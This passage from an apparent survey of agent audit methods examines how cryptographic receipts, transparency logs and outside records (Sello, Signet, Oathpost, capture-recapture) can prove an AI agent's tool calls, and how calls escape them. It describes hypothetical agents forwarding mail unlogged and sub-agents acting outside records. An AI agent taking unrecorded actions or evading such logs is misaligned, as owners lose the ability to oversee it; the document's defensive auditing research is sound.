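The agent carries an authorisation token, a signed pass that it presents to each service. In Sello, the token also contains the owner's public encryption key. The service has no other way to know whose agent is calling, and an agent that swapped in a different key would invalidate the token's signature. A call then runs as follows:

1. The service checks the token.
2. It performs the action or refuses.
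3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. It submits the signed receipt to a transparency log, which returns a proof that the log contains it.

A transparency log is a public Merkle tree that only grows. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' certificates. Independent witnesses sign the root of the tree, so the log's operator can't quietly rewrite old entries. Anyone can see a hash of the token and which service signed an entry, but only the owner can read the rest.

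To find the receipts, the owner hashes the token and queries the log for matching entries. For each one, the owner checks the log's proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

Because the receipt contains hashes and not the messages, the owner still has to get the mail server's reply from the operator. If the operator changed the reply to show five emails instead of three, it wouldn't match the hash. If the operator refused to hand over the reply, the owner would know a search took place but not what it returned. The format has an optional field where a service could state the count directly.

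### What a forger would need

Figuera assumes the adversary controls both the agent and the operator. The adversary can edit every local log, control the runtime and the network, and submit anything to the public log. It doesn't have the signing keys of honest services or the owner's decryption key. Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

Under these assumptions, an operator that wanted to forge a receipt for five messages would have to break into another organisation to get the mail server's private key. If it logged a receipt it had made without that key, the owner's signature check would reject it.

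Someone who stole a service's key could forge receipts until the service revoked the key. Sello rejects any receipt that entered the log at or after revocation. It uses the log's timestamp because a thief can backdate a receipt but not its entry in the log.

The owner also depends on the registry of public keys, which in the current version is a signed file from a single organisation. Figuera calls this a stopgap. Whoever runs the registry could list a false key for the mail server and sign receipts with it, so the operator must not control the registry.

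A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, and nothing in the receipt would show that it is false. If the task involved several services, the owner might notice that the others issued no matching receipts, which is suspicious but not proof. As with web proofs, an operator that runs its own search tool doesn't need to collude with anyone.

On an Apple M2 laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the input and output. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds.

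These tests used a mock log in the same process, so they don't include the delay of sending a receipt to a public log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. That way the agent doesn't have to wait, but a service that crashes between the two steps might never log the receipt.

### Signet and its two signatures

Signet, an open-source project from Prismer-AI, comes closest to Sello. At first only the agent signed. In *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, Signet's maintainer, willamhou, compares this to mailing a signed contract that nobody checks. Prismer-AI acknowledges that the agent's signature alone proves only that the agent intended to call a tool with certain arguments at a certain time. Later versions let the tool server add its own signature, which is meant to provide evidence that the call went ahead.

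Figuera describes this second signature but scores Signet "no" for receiver-side signing in a comparison table. Whether that is fair depends on who runs the server. Prismer-AI offers joint signing for "when you control both sides", and in Signet's proxy mode a program in front of the tool server adds both signatures locally. The software does not allow the same key for both roles, but an operator that ran the proxy would hold both keys, so the second signature would give the owner no extra protection. If an independent mail provider held the server's key, Signet would protect the owner from forgery much as Sello does.

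Signet keeps its receipts in a local log instead of a public one. In version 0.10, the server's signature also covers the outcome of the call, and the server can keep the same key after a restart. willamhou writes in *5 things missing from your AI agent audit logs* that the signature is invalid if the server records "executed" when the agent observed "failed". This overstates the protection, since a server can produce a valid signature over a false outcome.

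### Will services sign?

Figuera said in May 2026 that Sello had no adoption and conceded that services had no reason to issue receipts. The project has since released software that adds receipts to a tool with a few lines of code. But neither Sello's project page nor its Python package page, last updated on 16 June 2026, names a service that uses Sello. The project page also lists two important pieces as future work: checking proofs from a live public log and managing services' identities in production.

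Figuera hopes that regulators will require receipts, that payment systems will settle only calls that have them, or that customers will pay more for services that issue them. Regulation is unlikely to help soon, because the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Zhao (2026) also points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. If a service won't sign receipts, a web proof is the closest substitute.

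### Why a missing receipt proves so little

With every method covered so far, a valid receipt or proof shows at most that one call happened, and a missing receipt or proof doesn't rule out a call.

Zhao proves a general version of this. An agent might search the mailbox and stop, or it might search the mailbox and then forward two messages to a stranger while the operator records only the search. The operator's signed log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only that log has to reach the same verdict in both. The verdict "nothing was forwarded" would be wrong in the second case.

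The proof applies whenever an unrecorded violation could have happened without changing any independent record. Signatures, hash chains and published checkpoints of the operator's log make no difference, because the missing call was never in the log. Disproving a claim is much easier, because one authenticated record of the agent forwarding a message refutes the claim that it forwarded nothing.

Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's runtime kept about itself. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28.

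### How calls escape

The methods leave different gaps.

| Method | Calls that can leave the owner without evidence |
|---|---|
| NabaOS | Steps inside autonomous agents that the runtime doesn't control |
| ZeroClaw | Calls from the command line or by background sub-agents |
| Operator-run gateway | Calls that go around the gateway |
| VET | Calls whose proofs the operator withholds |
| Sello | Calls to services that don't issue receipts, and receipts that a log doesn't return |

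Basu states that NabaOS generates exactly one receipt per tool call, so its checker can detect both invented calls and calls that the agent omits from its answer. Basu later acknowledges that the runtime may not control an autonomous agent's internal calls during a long web task and can't issue receipts for them. The claim therefore holds only for calls that the runtime itself executes.

If one of ZeroClaw's background sub-agents forwarded two messages, the user would see a receipt for the search and nothing about the forwarding.

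Grigor and colleagues don't cover withheld results, so a dishonest operator can mislead people by publishing only some of its genuine results. Suppose it runs a trading agent 32 times, and in each run the agent makes five predictions that are no better than coin tosses. On average, one run will get all five right. The operator can publish that run with valid proofs and withhold the other 31.

With Sello, an operator that knew the owner's mail password could log in without the agent's token. The mail server would then lack the owner's key, which it needs to encrypt a receipt.

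Even a receipt for every call may not cover every action. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) gave an agent a tool that runs a script containing many operations. The agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, but the logs recorded each script as a single call. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage from record fidelity, which is whether a record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. For example, a log that lists a database call without its query or result covers the call but has poor fidelity.

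### Ten receipts out of twenty

A receipt can also exist and never reach the owner. In Figuera's example, a log contains twenty receipts for an agent and returns only ten. All ten pass every check, and the owner can't tell that the other ten exist. The log's operator may be dishonest, but there are innocent causes too. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may not support searches by token hash without extra software, and an owner might simply query the wrong log. Figuera discusses three partial remedies:

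- **Authenticated query results.** The log signs a statement that its answer includes every matching entry up to a certain size of the log. If another receipt turns up later, the owner can prove that the statement was false. A draft internet standard points in this direction, but Sello doesn't yet specify such a mechanism.
- **Full log audits.** The owner downloads the whole log and searches it locally. The owner can also recompute the root and compare it with the one the witnesses signed, which would expose a missing entry. This defeats omission by the log's operator, but a log with a billion Sello receipts would contain at least 467 gigabytes.
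- **Several logs.** The service sends each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner queries them all. One dishonest log can't hide a receipt unless all the others hide it too.

None of these helps if the receipt never reached a log. For that case, Figuera proposes but has not built "heartbeats", regular signed messages that chosen services send whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would suggest that someone is blocking receipts. But the operator could block the heartbeats too, and nobody would notice a call to a service outside the chosen group.

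### Writing the record first

Some records go missing because of a crash, not dishonesty. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a way to prevent this in Oathpost, which decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain before returning it. If it can't write the record, it returns an error instead.

Shaw made 155,946 requests over 70 runs while crashing, freezing or cutting off parts of the system, and found no returned decision missing from the record. Shaw also tested a weaker version that could answer before the record was safely on disk. It lost seven decisions over five runs, but every hash chain still passed verification.

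At low load, writing the record takes about 45% of the server's time per decision. A single customer could make about 58 decisions a second on the test laptop before delays became too long. If Oathpost's client gets no answer, by default it lets the call run and leaves a marker in a local file. An operator that wants no call to run without a recorded decision has to choose a stricter setting.

The records also list decisions rather than executed calls, so an owner who counted every record as a call would overcount. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests left a record although the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's deadline.

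Oathpost's approach works against faults but not against a dishonest operator, which could run the agent without consulting Oathpost at all.

### Comparing with a second record

To detect omissions, Zhao proposes comparing the operator's log with a record that someone else keeps at a point every relevant action must pass through. In a hypothetical case, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The signed log still passes verification, so only the gateway's record reveals the extra email. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent it, because a person could have used the same account.

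In the mailbox case, the mail provider's own record of sent messages could serve this purpose. It would show the two forwarded messages whether or not the operator issued receipts for them. The owner would need a similar record from every other service the agent can use, but commands run on the operator's own machine would still leave no outside record.

Even if no single record is complete, the overlap between two of them can indicate how much both have missed. Theodoro applies capture-recapture, a statistical method for estimating the size of hidden populations, to agents' logs. If one log contains n₁ actions, another contains n₂, and m actions appear in both, the simplest estimate of the total is

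N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

Suppose the agent's activity log contains 80 actions, a record of mailbox changes contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The activity log includes 48 of the 60 changes, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two records together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are probably missing from both.

Theodoro tested a version of this on a live system while repeatedly shutting down and restarting its logging components. The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is not enough to show that the method meets its 90% target.

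A simpler approach is to number every action and look for gaps. In Theodoro's simulations, this worked well when every action received a number and records were lost independently. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the interval estimated from gaps contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials, compared with 92.6% for capture-recapture.

But capture-recapture assumes that the records don't tend to miss the same actions. Theodoro raised the rate of lost log entries by a fifth for the actions that the record of changes couldn't show. The interval then contained the true total in only 19% of trials, and the output showed no sign of the error. A dishonest operator would create a much stronger bias by deleting the forwarded messages from its logs and leaving the harmless searches in.
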